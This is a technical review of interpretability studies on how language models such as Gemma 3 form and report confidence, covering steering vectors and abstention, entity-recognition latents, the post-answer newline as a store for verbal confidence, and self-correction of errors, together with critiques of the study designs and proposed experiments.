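Steering could affect abstention by changing the model's confidence or by changing its policy, the rule that turns confidence into a decision. Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to separate the two, which estimates how much of an effect passes through measured intermediate quantities, called mediators.

The first mediator, M₁, is the net confidence shift:

M₁ = (change in the best real answer's probability) − (change in the probability of abstaining)

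For example, if steering raises the best answer from 0.37 to 0.45 and lowers abstention from 0.25 to 0.15, M₁ is 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18.

The second mediator, M₂, measures a change in policy. The researchers fitted one curve to the unsteered runs and another to the steered runs, each predicting abstention from the best answer's probability. M₂ is the steered curve's prediction minus the unsteered curve's, both taken at the probability observed on a given trial. For example, if the best answer has a probability of 0.4, and the curves predict a 30% chance of abstaining without steering and a 25% chance with it, M₂ is −0.05.

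They then estimated how strongly steering (X) changes each mediator, and how strongly each mediator changes the log-odds of abstaining:

M₁ = a₁X and M₂ = a₂X

log-odds of abstaining = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂

X is the steering strength, positive for the high-confidence vector and negative for the low-confidence one. The effect through each mediator is the product of its two coefficients, and c′ is the effect that doesn't pass through either mediator.

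| Path | Steering to mediator (a) | Mediator to abstention (b) | Effect | Size relative to the total effect of −0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence shift | 0.11 | −5.15 | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Policy shift | −0.0038 | 56.6 | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Neither | – | – | −0.32 | about 39% |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering works mainly by redistributing confidence. They report that the two mediators together account for 93.3% of the total effect. The direct effect is about two-fifths as large as the total. These effects add up to more than 100% because the model of abstention is nonlinear, as the paper acknowledges, so the percentages are not shares of a whole.

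Difficulty could also distort the result. If steering moved confidence more on easy questions, and Gemma abstained less on those anyway, confidence would look more influential than it is. This concern is reasonable for this kind of task, since Ackerman found that models' decisions followed objective difficulty more closely when they could pass than when they could delegate. However, controlling for difficulty changed little. The confidence path came to 71.0% with a difficulty score based on GPT-4o's accuracy and 70.5% with one based on Gemma's own.

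### Why the mediator nearly determines the outcome

A more basic problem, which the paper does not discuss, is that M₁ and the abstention decision come from the same five probabilities. Under greedy decoding, Gemma abstains when "5" is more probable than every real answer. Temperature scaling does not change the order of the options, so this is the same as saying that the calibrated margin is negative. If m₀ is the margin on a question without steering, the margin with steering is m₀ + M₁. Apart from ties and replies that are not one of the five numbers, Gemma therefore abstains exactly when

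M₁ < −m₀

M₁ comes from the same output that determines whether Gemma abstains on a question, so any steering that changes that decision must also change M₁, whatever it does inside the network. The paper notes that the causal interpretation assumes steering shifts confidence and that this shift then affects abstention, but M₁ isn't an earlier step in that sequence.

An invented example shows how little M₁ can distinguish. The first row of the table uses Gemma's average probabilities without steering. One imaginary vector changes only the scaled logit of "5", lowering it by 1, while the other changes only the leading answer's scaled logit, raising it by 0.61.

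| | Best answer | Abstaining | M₁ | Best answer's share among the four real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.37 | 0.25 | – | 49% |
| "5" becomes less likely | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 49% |
| The leading answer becomes stronger | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 64% |

Both vectors produce the same M₁, which is close to the value implied by the study's coefficient at full strength (0.11 × 2 = 0.22), but the first does not change the model's preferences among the answers. With both vectors, the best answer gains probability and abstention loses it, a pattern Kumaran and colleagues describe as a redistribution of confidence. They also report a correlation of −0.89 between these two changes. Some negative correlation is unavoidable because the five probabilities must add up to 1.

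M₂ does not solve the problem, because a vector that favours "5" makes the model more likely to choose "5" over the best answer, whatever that answer's probability. This shifts the fitted curve, so part of the bias counts as a policy change. The same bias can therefore appear in both mediators.

The last column of the table separates the two explanations. Kumaran and colleagues already calculated the probabilities of the four real answers without the abstention option when they compared unsteered prompts. The same calculation on the steered runs would show whether steering strengthened the leading answer or only discouraged abstention.

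### Confidence or a tendency to abstain

The vector might contain a tendency to abstain, because it comes from prompts that already offer that option and its margin includes the option's probability. A vector from the four-option prompt could not contain a tendency to choose "5". Kumaran and colleagues say they did not use one because steering vectors conventionally come from the context in which researchers apply them, and because only the prompt with an abstention option engages the confidence that the model uses to decide whether to abstain.

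The practical concern is fair, because adding the option to abstain sometimes changed Gemma's top choice among the four real answers. That choice stayed the same on 77.5% of the questions Gemma then answered and on 66.9% of those on which it abstained. A vector from the earlier prompt might therefore have failed for reasons unrelated to confidence. But taking the vector from the later prompt makes a positive result harder to interpret, because the vector may work by acting on the decision that confidence is supposed to explain.

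The group averages offer some support for the paper's interpretation. The best answer held about 73% of the probability given to real answers in the high-margin group and about 40% in the low-margin group. Abstention fell from 0.27 in the low-margin group to 0.12 in the high-margin group, but it would have fallen to about 0.14 simply by shrinking in proportion as the best answer took up more of the total. The groups therefore seem to differ mostly in how strongly Gemma favoured one answer. However, these averages describe the questions used to build the vector, and the part of the vector that changes behaviour could still be the part related to abstaining.

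The vector also lowers abstention across questions on which Gemma favours different answers. A preference for one of the four answers is unlikely to explain this, because a fixed push towards answer 2 would help the leading answer when it is 2 and hurt it when it is 3. Gemma's state at these layers seems to contain a more general signal. The signal could represent confidence and strengthen whichever answer leads, or it could equally represent abstaining, which could have a fixed direction because it is always the same option.

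A third possibility is that the vector reflects how odd the list of answers looks, since the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that the peak in the middle layers suggests a confidence signal upstream of the output. The peak does suggest that the vector acts on something earlier than the final logits, but that could be a tendency to abstain, formed in the middle layers before the model turns it into the number 5. Wong and colleagues similarly found that a model picks an option before attaching its letter. In their models, the likely choice was already readable at the line break after the last option, so layer 31 at the colon may not come before the choice of answer.

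The experiment therefore shows that activity along this direction at the colon can affect whether Gemma abstains. It doesn't yet show that the direction represents confidence in an answer, or that such confidence exists before Gemma has chosen the answer.

### Recognising a name

Some interventions act much earlier, while the model is still reading the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signals that distinguish names a model has facts about from names it does not. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate an activation as the sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a latent, and the latent's activation is how strongly that direction is present.

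The researchers asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then compared how often each latent was active at the last token of known and unknown names, and selected the latents that separated the two groups in all four categories.

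One latent in the smaller model responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*. The best latents appeared in the middle layers. In a further check, the latents for unknown names were more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

The autoencoders and the search used the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions, so abstention played no part in this selection. Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version with the same latents while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. They also steered with ten random latents for comparison. In the smaller model, strengthening the unknown-name latent led it to decline almost every question in all four categories. Strengthening the known-name latent slightly reduced refusals, and removing the unknown-name direction from all the weights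 that write to the residual stream greatly reduced them. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

This avoids the main problem with Gemma 3's vector, because a direction found without any refusals can't get its effect from having been selected for them. But the intervention was far stronger, with an added vector about twice as long as the residual stream, compared with at most 6% of its length in the abstention study. The researchers added the vector at the tokens that close the user's message as well as at the name, so the effect on refusals doesn't come only from when the model reads the name.

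The unknown-name latent can also interfere with the answer. When a model recalls a fact about a person, later attention heads attend to the person's name and copy the relevant information to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and that strengthening the unknown-name latent at the last token of a known name reduced that attention. A model steered this way may decline to answer because it can no longer retrieve the fact. Its low confidence would then be accurate, because the intervention would have changed the evidence for the answer as well as the model's assessment of it.

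The latents strongly controlled refusal but had only a limited effect on the model's stated confidence. When the prompt asked whether the model was sure it knew a player or film, strengthening the unknown-name latent lowered the logit of "Yes" relative to "No", and strengthening the known-name latent raised it slightly. Even without steering, the smaller model favoured "Yes" for unknown names.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to use a similar mechanism. Features that lead it to say it cannot answer seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question, and features for known names and answers suppress them. The model does not recognise the name Michael Batkin, and it apologises when a user asks which sport he plays. Strengthening the features for known answers makes it name a seemingly random sport instead. However, strengthening the features for unfamiliar names was not enough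 to stop it from naming Michael Jordan's sport. Most of these interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the features identified so far probably explain only part of the behaviour.

An error by the same model shows why recognising a name is different from having confidence in an answer. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to keep the model from declining. Features for known names and answers were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually led the model to decline.

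Name recognition is the clearest case so far of a signal that forms before the answer and influences abstention. It appears at the name, before attention heads retrieve the fact. But it only indicates whether the model has information about a person or thing. For the question about the Frank Rosenblatt Award, the signal might reflect that Rosenblatt is a familiar name, which is little help in determining whether Michael Sugeno received the award in 2010.

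### Changing the report but not the accuracy

A more selective intervention would change the model's confidence without changing its answer. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports something close to this in Llama 3.1 8B, where intervening on relevant directions in the model's activations affected its confidence reports but largely preserved the accuracy of its answers.

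The study used two tasks. In one, the model stated its confidence, and the researchers compared this with its uncertainty over the answer options when it answered directly in a separate pass. In the other, a delegate game, the model chose whether to answer or delegate. Stated confidence already agreed with the measured uncertainty better than chance in the pretrained model, and further training improved the agreement. Training on the delegate game also improved the confidence reports, even though its labels were only "answer" or "delegate", not confidence levels. After training, the model's internal state when it reported its confidence contained more information about its uncertainty over the answers.

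This suggests that stated confidence and the decision to delegate depend on some of the same information. This also makes it less likely that the interventions changed confidence only by damaging the model's ability to answer, which steering with the unknown-name latent might do.

A model's accuracy can stay the same even when its answers change. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and an intervention turns 10 right answers into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones. Its accuracy is still 60%, but 20 answers have changed. To show that confidence changed separately from the answers, researchers need to compare the answers question by question.

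The result also doesn't establish when the confidence formed. The directions came from the model's state when it reported its confidence, and the uncertainty they track came from a separate pass. Intervening on the report could therefore change how the model expresses an assessment it has already made. The answer's accuracy would then stay the same even if confidence formed only after the answer.

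### What a decisive intervention would need

None of these experiments separates confidence from both the answer and the tendency to abstain. To do so, an experiment would need to meet three conditions.

Researchers would have to find the confidence direction without using abstention data. They could contrast high- and low-confidence questions in the four-option prompt and add the resulting vector in the five-option prompt. If abstention changed, a learned tendency to choose "5" in the vector could not explain the change, because the four-option prompt lacks that option. They should compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same length. If abstention did not change, the result would be less informative, because the two prompts differ in more than the extra option.

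Ferrando and colleagues also found a latent that could serve as a starting point. Its activation at the last token before the chat model's reply distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. They selected it using only questions the model had answered, so it did not depend on refusals. But it also responds to text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation, so it may represent the idea of something being unknown rather than the model's own uncertainty.

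The model would also have to choose the same answer to each question with and without steering. This is hard to check when the model responds with a single number that stands for either an answer or abstention, because a model that abstains never writes its answer. A better design would have the model first choose one of the four answers and then, at a later token, decide whether to give or withhold it. Researchers could then compare only the questions on which the answer stayed the same. Confidence in the answer and the decision to abstain would also come from different outputs, so the measurements would not link them automatically, and a mediation analysis could test whether they are linked.

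Even then, an unchanged answer would not prove that a separate evaluation exists, because in a first-order account, strengthening the leading answer raises confidence without changing the choice. The result would show that confidence affects abstention, but not whether that confidence is anything more than the strength of the answer.

Finally, the researchers would have to add the vector only before the model chooses its answer. The colon after "Answer:" is the last position before the written answer, and the model may already have chosen by then. The researchers would first need to find where the same model makes its choice, for instance with activation patching. They could then steer only at earlier positions or layers, so that the change would have to reach the abstention decision through the network's own computation, as a natural confidence signal would.

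With multiple-choice questions, it may be hard to change a model's confidence before it chooses an answer. Confidence in one listed answer over the others can't form until the model has processed the last option, and the model may choose its answer at that point too. If the choice and the confidence form together there, researchers can't separate them by position in the text and would have to look for a difference between layers.

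## How verbal confidence is stored just after the answer

Steering a model before it answers can change the answer along with the confidence. Putting the answer in the prompt avoids this problem, because an intervention at a later token can't change earlier text. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B its own answers to rate and tested two hypotheses about where the ratings come from.

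Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes confidence only when it has to give a rating, by combining features of the question and the answer at the last token of the prompt. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model computes confidence automatically along with the answer, stores it close to the answer, and retrieves it when it has to give a rating.

### Why the newline is a good place to look

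The questions came from TriviaQA, and most answers were a few tokens long. Gemma answered each question in one prompt, and the researchers then pasted its answer into a second prompt, where it had to choose one of ten confidence classes without any reasoning. Gemma got 77.4% of 7,858 questions right, and its ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71.

One trivia question asks what a hare's nest is called, and the answer is "form". The table follows the rating prompt from top to bottom.

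| Part of the prompt | What the model has read by then |
|---|---|
| Opening sentence | That a question and its own earlier answer will follow |
| "What is the name for a hare's nest?" | The question |
| Colon after "Answer" (pre-answer token) | The question, but no answer |
| "form" | The question and the answer |
| Line break after the answer (post-answer newline) | The question and the answer, but no request for a rating |
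| "Classify your confidence" and the ten classes | The question, the answer and part of the request |
| Colon after the last "Confidence" (rating colon) | Everything |

The newline is the first position after the answer, and the causal mask prevents the state there from depending on the request that follows. If that state already encodes an assessment of the answer, Gemma did not need the request to produce it.

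The experiments show what Gemma computes when it reads a question and its own answer but has not yet read a request for a rating. They don't quite show that confidence forms while the model generates its answer, which is how Kumaran and colleagues describe the result. When Gemma wrote its answers, it had already read the instructions about confidence, which came at the start of the prompt. The rating prompt moves them to the end, so the newline state in the experiments is not the state that existed when Gemma first finished its answer. Gemma may well compute the same thing when it answers a question in ordinary use, but confirming this would require activations from an answering prompt that never mentions confidence.

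### Interventions at a single position

In four of the experiments, the researchers changed the residual stream at one position and one layer at a time. The main control was the token right after the newline. That token is almost as close to the answer and can attend to the same text, so if only changes at the newline had an effect, the cause would not be a general disturbance near the answer.

| Intervention | Post-answer newline | Rating colon | Token after the newline |
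|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strongest at layers 21–25 | Strongest at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Restoring after corruption | Partial recovery, peak at layer 25 | Nearly full recovery, mostly after layer 30 | No recovery |
| Ablation | Partial disruption, peak at layer 25 | Partial disruption, mostly after layer 30 | No effect |
| Swapping between questions | Shift towards the donor, peak at layer 26 | Shift towards the donor, at later layers | No effect |

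The researchers built a confidence vector much as in the abstention study, but from 25 correct answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". They added it at a strength of 2 or 5 while Gemma rated 200 other answers. This raised Gemma's average rating above the unsteered average of 0.55, and adding the opposite vector lowered it. GPT-4o mini found no hedging words such as "maybe" in the answers, so the vector can't simply encode cautious wording.

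Kumaran and colleagues write that all their interventions kept the activations within their natural range, but the stronger steering did not. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Activations at the newline from different questions normally have a similarity of at least 0.998, but steering at strength 5 lowered the similarity between the steered and original activations to 0.992–0.994. The main result still holds, because steering at strength 2 stayed within the range and also changed the ratings. In addition, steering at the next token disturbed its activations about as much but did not change the ratings.

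The second experiment tested whether the newline's state is enough to bring back a high rating after the model has lost access to the answer. The researchers replaced the answer's embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, with averages from 100 other trials. On answers that Gemma had rated highly, its rating then fell to the lowest class. They next put back the original state at a single position and calculated how much of the loss it recovered:

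recovery = (restored − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

At layer 25, restoring the newline recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the token after it. For example, if corruption had lowered a rating from 0.85 to 0.05, a 24.3% recovery would raise it to about 0.24. Kumaran and colleagues expected only partial recovery, because the corrupted answer still affects every other position. The nearly full recovery at the rating colon is less informative, because that position's state directly determines the rating in the last layers.

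Ablation tests whether the model's confidence rating depends on the state at a given position. The researchers replaced that state with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which removes information specific to the question. At the newline, this changed some of Gemma's ratings and weakened its preference for the original class where the rating stayed the same. The rest of the information behind the rating must come from other positions or from layers that the ablation left intact.

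### Swapping confident and unconfident states

The newline could influence the rating by carrying the answer's content rather than by storing confidence. To separate these explanations, the researchers copied the newline's state from one question (the donor) into another (the recipient), while keeping the recipient's question and answer in the prompt.

Any such swap introduces content from an unrelated question. The researchers therefore compared swaps between questions with different confidence levels to swaps between questions with the same level, using the same recipients. They also matched donors and recipients by question and answer length. Low-confidence donors lowered high ratings, and high-confidence donors raised low ones, by more than same-confidence swaps changed them. Each condition used 400 recipients, but only 221 low-confidence trials were available, so the researchers reused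 some.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the newline does more than encode content that correlates with confidence. The swaps rule out content specific to one question as the explanation, such as the fact that it concerns hares, because that would not push ratings in a consistent direction. They don't rule out general features that confident trials tend to share, such as having a famous name or a common word as the answer. If the newline encoded that the answer was a famous name, the model could use that information at the rating colon to compute confidence after the request, consistent with the just-in-time hypothesis. Steering doesn't rule this out either, since the steering vector also comes from confident and unconfident trials.

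The order of the layers doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses either. Information at the newline can affect the rating only if later positions read it, so changes to the newline have to act before the final layers, whatever the information is. The just-in-time hypothesis also predicts this order if the newline supplies some of the features used in the rating.

### Tracing the route by blocking attention

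The more direct test is to block the routes by which information travels. If researchers zero the attention weight from the rating colon to the answer, information can no longer pass directly from the answer to the colon. The next table shows how many ratings changed when they blocked different routes in the long prompt with ten classes.

| Blocked route | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
| Rating colon reading the token after the newline (control) | about 10% |
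| Rating colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| Rating colon reading the newline | no effect |
| All later tokens reading the newline | 20% |
| All later tokens reading the last answer token | 50% |
| The same, except that the newline can still read it | 20% |
| All later tokens reading any answer token | 70% |
| The same, except that the newline can still read them | 40% |

The rating colon doesn't need to attend directly to the question or the answer, which is strong evidence against the just-in-time hypothesis as Kumaran and colleagues define it. But it doesn't need to attend directly to the newline either. The researchers suggest that information from the newline reaches the colon through the more than one hundred tokens of instructions between them.

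They therefore repeated the test with a much shorter prompt, which asked only for a digit from 0 to 9. They used 500 questions and blocked attention in 12 neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention from the rating colon to the newline now changed up to about 21% of ratings, and the effect peaked at layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10%, the same as the control. Blocking attention from the newline to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect peaked earlier, at layers 22 to 28. In the short prompt, some of the information therefore travels from the answer to the newline and from there to the rating.

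How much of it takes this route is less clear. Kumaran and colleagues consider cached retrieval the dominant mechanism, though not the only one. However, in the long prompt, cutting off the newline changed 20% of ratings, but cutting off the answer changed 70%. Most of the answer's influence can evidently reach the rating without the newline. Blocking one route may understate how much the model normally uses it, because other routes can compensate.

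The other routes could include a broader kind of just-in-time computation, in which the model assesses the answer at the instruction tokens and passes the result to the rating colon. The instruction tokens come after the request has begun and can attend to the answer, so the rating colon would not have to. The last row of the table bears on this possibility because only the newline could attend to the answer there. Gemma gave the same rating on 60% of trials, although some of these matches may be due to chance, since it used the higher classes most often. The ratings on the other 40% may depend on computation after the request.

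### What the probes found

The researchers also trained linear probes on activations from 3,000 questions to predict either the rating or whether the answer was right. Both could be decoded from earlier layers at the newline than at the rating colon, as the cached retrieval hypothesis predicts.

The probes also detected information about confidence at the token after the newline and at the colon after an earlier "Confidence" in the instructions, but steering had no effect at either position. A researcher using only probes could have mistaken either one for the source of the rating.

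A further analysis tested whether the newline only summarises how probable the answer's tokens were. A common summary of an answer with n tokens is the mean log-probability:

mean log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ the probability of the second, and so on. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the mean is (−0.69 − 0.11)/2 = −0.40. Dividing by n keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens.

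Kumaran and colleagues calculated six summaries of this kind from the run in which Gemma wrote its answers. They then measured how much of the variance in Gemma's later ratings each summary explained.

| Summary of the answer's log-probabilities | Variance in ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Lowest token | 10.1% |
| Mean | 8.4% |
| First token | 7.0% |
| Variance across tokens | 5.1% |
| Last token | 3.9% |
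| Highest token | 2.5% |
| All six together | 10.0% |

The researchers used variance partitioning to measure what the newline's activations add to the log-probabilities. They predicted the rating from the log-probabilities alone, then from both together. The difference in R² is the share of variance that only the activations explain. At layer 40 this difference was 0.38. The log-probabilities alone explained 10% of the variance, and adding the activations raised that to about 48%.

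Gemma also rated its answers in the first prompt, where the log-probabilities were measured. The mean log-probability explained 4.9% of the variance in those ratings, even less than in the ratings from the second prompt, so taking the log-probabilities and ratings from different prompts doesn't seem to have put the log-probabilities at a disadvantage. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63, so even Gemma's first rating of an answer explained only 40% of the variance in its second.

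The newline state therefore contains much more information about the coming rating than the answer's probabilities do, but some of this extra information may not contribute to the rating. It peaked at layer 40, and the blocking experiment suggests that the transfer of information from the newline to the rating colon is mostly complete by then. Information that first appears at layer 40 would be too late to affect the rating by that route.

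### Is the stored signal a separate evaluation?

Kumaran and colleagues take these results as support for a second-order account, in which Gemma evaluates how well its answer fits the question. The variance partitioning does count against the simplest first-order account, in which the rating is a readout of token probabilities.

A different first-order account is still possible. An internal signal for how strongly the evidence supports an answer could determine both the answer and the rating, yet correlate only weakly with token probabilities, because those also depend on wording. For example, Gemma's internal signal may strongly support "form" as the name for a hare's nest while the probability is split between "form" and "a form", which lowers the log-probability of either reply. To exclude this account, researchers would need a measure of support for the answer that does not depend on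 its wording, such as the share of sampled answers that mean the same thing.

The extra information in the ratings also didn't make them more accurate than the mean log-probability, which separated right from wrong answers slightly better (AUROC 0.75, against 0.71 for the ratings). Much of that extra information is therefore about something other than correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that it reflects the model's readiness to stand by its answer.

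A signal that identifies errors the model has already made would be better evidence for a separate evaluation. Kumaran and colleagues looked for such a signal at the same newline in their work on error correction.

### Other prompts, datasets and models

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the steering, restoring, ablation and swap experiments in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model with 28 layers. Changes at the newline again affected the ratings, while changes at the next token had little effect. The rating colon mattered at later layers than the newline. Steering was weaker than in Gemma. Qwen seldom used the extreme classes, so the researchers had to contrast "Likely" with "Unlikely", which differ less in confidence and may have produced a weaker vector. The blocking results, which are the best evidence for the route through the newline, come only from Gemma.

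Gemma showed the same pattern when it rated its answers from 0 to 100, and when it rated its answers to maths problems and to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. On MMLU, where Gemma rated most of its answers highly, swapping in confident states raised low ratings, but swapping in unconfident states had little effect on high ones.

The original team ran all of these replications, as well as the closest follow-up, in which Kumaran also examined the post-answer state in Gemma 4. The researchers kept the wording of each prompt fixed, so it is also unknown whether small changes in phrasing would alter the result.

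The confidence a model expresses may not faithfully reflect the confidence it has stored. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, gave nearly the highest possible rating more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. It also describes Miao and Ungar's finding that calibration and verbal confidence correspond to orthogonal directions in the residual stream, which agrees with the weak relationship between log-probabilities and ratings in Gemma.

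*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) searches for the connections between model components that cause inflated confidence ratings. If some of these connections act between the newline and the output, a model could store a sensible assessment at the newline and still report too much confidence. Comparing a probe's estimate at the newline with the final rating, separately for right and wrong answers, would show whether the inflation arises before or after the newline.

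### Could the newline inherit an earlier signal?

The results show that confidence forms before the model is asked for a rating, but not that it forms before the model chooses an answer. The newline comes after the complete answer. Steering at the last answer token affected the rating, but steering at the first did not.

Kumaran and colleagues left the last answer token out of their other experiments because it is part of the answer, so a change there could alter the model's confidence or its reading of the answer. This is a sensible reason to prefer the newline for testing what the signal represents, but it leaves the timing less precise. The assessment could already exist at the last answer token, with the newline only receiving it, so the evidence places the assessment at or after the end of the answer.

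The newline can also attend to everything before the answer, so part of its signal might have formed earlier. This is plausible because probes on the pre-answer token partly predicted Gemma's later ratings in the abstention study, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted success on trivia from activations at the end of the question. The newline might combine an early estimate of whether the model can answer the question with a later evaluation of the answer.

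To test whether information from before the answer contributes to the ratings, Kumaran and colleagues repeated three of their interventions, steering, restoring and ablation, at the pre-answer token. None changed the ratings. A probe at that token could partly predict the coming rating, with an R² of about 0.2, compared with about 0.75 at the newline. The newline figure is higher than the 48% implied by the variance partitioning, possibly because the two analyses set the regression's penalty differently. The researchers conclude that Gemma has access to evidence from the moment of answering but doesn't primarily use it for its ratings.

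Of the three null results, the one from steering is the most informative, because the same method worked at the newline. The restoring test was very unlikely to succeed because the answer's tokens remained corrupted, and even a model that had been certain it knew the answer should give a scrambled one a low rating. Ablation removed the signal at only one token and one layer, which leaves copies elsewhere intact.

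None of these tests covers signals stored in the question. Ferrando and colleagues found that activations at a name's tokens encode whether the model recognizes the name. The newline could read such a signal from the question without involving the pre-answer token. Kumaran and colleagues blocked the newline's attention to the answer but not to the question, so their experiments do not measure how much this route contributes to verbal confidence.

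The collapse in ratings after corruption shows that Gemma needs a readable answer to give a high rating, but it doesn't show that Gemma checks whether the answer is right. *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2026) identifies a cause of overconfidence called "answer-independence", in which stated confidence depends too little on the answer. A rating with this flaw might drop when the answer is meaningless but stay high when the answer is plausible and wrong.

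A better experiment would pair each question with two plausible answers of the same length. For the hare question, these could be "form" and "sett" (a badger's home). The causal mask makes every state before the answer identical in the two versions, so any difference at the newline must come from the answer or from processing after it. If the newline signal fell sharply for "sett", the model would be evaluating the answer, whereas a signal that barely changed would mostly reflect the question.

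The size of the change would show how much the evaluation contributes, but the rest of the signal would not necessarily be inherited from before the answer. Suppose the signal, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9 for the right answer and 0.7 for the wrong one on an easy question, and 0.5 and 0.3 on a hard question. Changing the answer shifts the signal by 0.2, and changing the question shifts it by 0.4. The shift of 0.4 could come from a judgement the model made before answering, or the model could have judged the difficulty only at the newline, by reading the question again.

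A second experiment would have to separate these possibilities by changing confidence before the answer while keeping the answer's text fixed. Researchers could steer the model's activations at the name in the question, at the end of the question and at the pre-answer token, over several layers, and measure both the signal at the newline and the final rating. If both changed, they could repeat the steering while holding the newline's activations at their original values. If the rating then returned to its original level, this would show that the early signal had affected the rating through the newline.

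Steering at the name would need another check because it can also make the fact harder for the model to recall, in which case a fresh evaluation at the newline would give a lower rating too. The researchers could test for this by asking the model to choose between the two answers under the same steering. If it still preferred "form" as strongly as before but its confidence at the newline had fallen, a loss of recall would be an unlikely explanation, and the newline would probably have inherited part of its signal.

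## Error detection and commitment in confidence formed after the answer

A model's rating of its own answer may only reflect how strongly it favoured that answer. Error detection is a better test of whether the model evaluates the answer separately from choosing it. Under greedy decoding, the model gives the answer that its selection signal favours most. If confidence came from this signal alone, the model could give its answer low confidence but would have no basis for rating another answer higher.

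Suppose a user asks a model what a hare's nest is called. The model gives "sett" a probability of 0.35 and "form", the right answer, 0.25, divides the rest among other words, and answers "sett". If the user asks whether that is correct, the model should say "no", because the answer is more likely wrong than right. If the user then asks for its best answer, it should still say "sett", because switching to "form" would lower its chance of being right from 35% to 25%. A model can therefore reject its answer on low confidence alone, but it needs information that the first choice did not use to find a better one.

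### Checking and correcting trivia answers

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions in three steps. Gemma first wrote a short answer and a confidence rating, without any reasoning. In a second prompt, they showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, and Gemma replied "Y" or "N". In a third prompt, they repeated all of this, including the reply, and asked what it believed the correct answer was.

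Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. About a third of the new answers were right, and accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

The first ranking of answers alone can't easily explain this improvement. The reported rates imply that Gemma rejected about 650 answers, of which about 110, or a sixth, were right. Even if it had then changed all 110 correct answers, its second answers would have been right on about a quarter of these questions. If the first ranking had reflected all the information Gemma had, the second-ranked answer would not have been right more often than the first-ranked one. Gemma must have gained some information after its first answer.

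That information may not have come from evaluating the answer. The first prompt prohibited reasoning but the third did not, and the second answers often included some reasoning, which gave Gemma more tokens to work out the answer. The marking may also have favoured longer replies. GPT-4o marked both sets of answers and agreed with exact text matching on 93.2% of the first answers but only 83.8% of the second. A useful control would have been to ask each question again with reasoning allowed, but without showing the earlier answer or the "Y" or "N".

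### What the newline predicts

Most of the study's AUROCs measure how well a signal predicts Gemma's "Y" or "N" reply, rather than how well it predicts whether Gemma's answer was right. Across all trials, the answer's mean log-probability predicted the reply with an AUROC of 0.668, and adding verbal confidence raised this to 0.832. Verbal confidence was no better than log-probability at predicting whether the first answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.76.

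The researchers also trained linear probes on the post-answer newline in the second prompt, before the request to verify the answer. The next table compares the layer 30 probe with the other signals. The combined column uses log-probability and verbal confidence. It also uses the first answer's correctness in the first row and the strength of the "Y" or "N" in the last three.

| What the signal predicts | Trials | Log-probability | Verbal confidence | Combined | Newline probe |
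|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Y" or "N" | All 7,223 | 0.665 | 0.800 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| "Y" or "N" | 1,764 wrong first answers | 0.530 | 0.703 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether the answer changes | 1,764 wrong first answers | 0.508 | 0.657 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether the second answer is right | 1,764 wrong first answers | 0.526 | 0.567 | 0.724 | 0.751 |
| Whether the second answer is right | 856 wrong first answers that changed | 0.518 | 0.524 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

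The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for some of these comparisons. For wrong answers, for example, it reports 0.737 for verbal confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the newline contains more information about the model's accuracy than its ratings convey. The first two rows do not show this, because they concern the coming reply. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the "Y" or "N" but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. The high AUROC is also less surprising than it looks, because every verification prompt ends with the same words and Gemma decodes greedily, so the text up to the newline already determines the reply. The new finding is that a linear probe can predict the reply at that point.

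The last row is the best evidence that the newline contains information about whether Gemma can correct an error. Once Gemma had changed its answer, the probe was the only signal that separated successful from failed corrections, and it did so only weakly.

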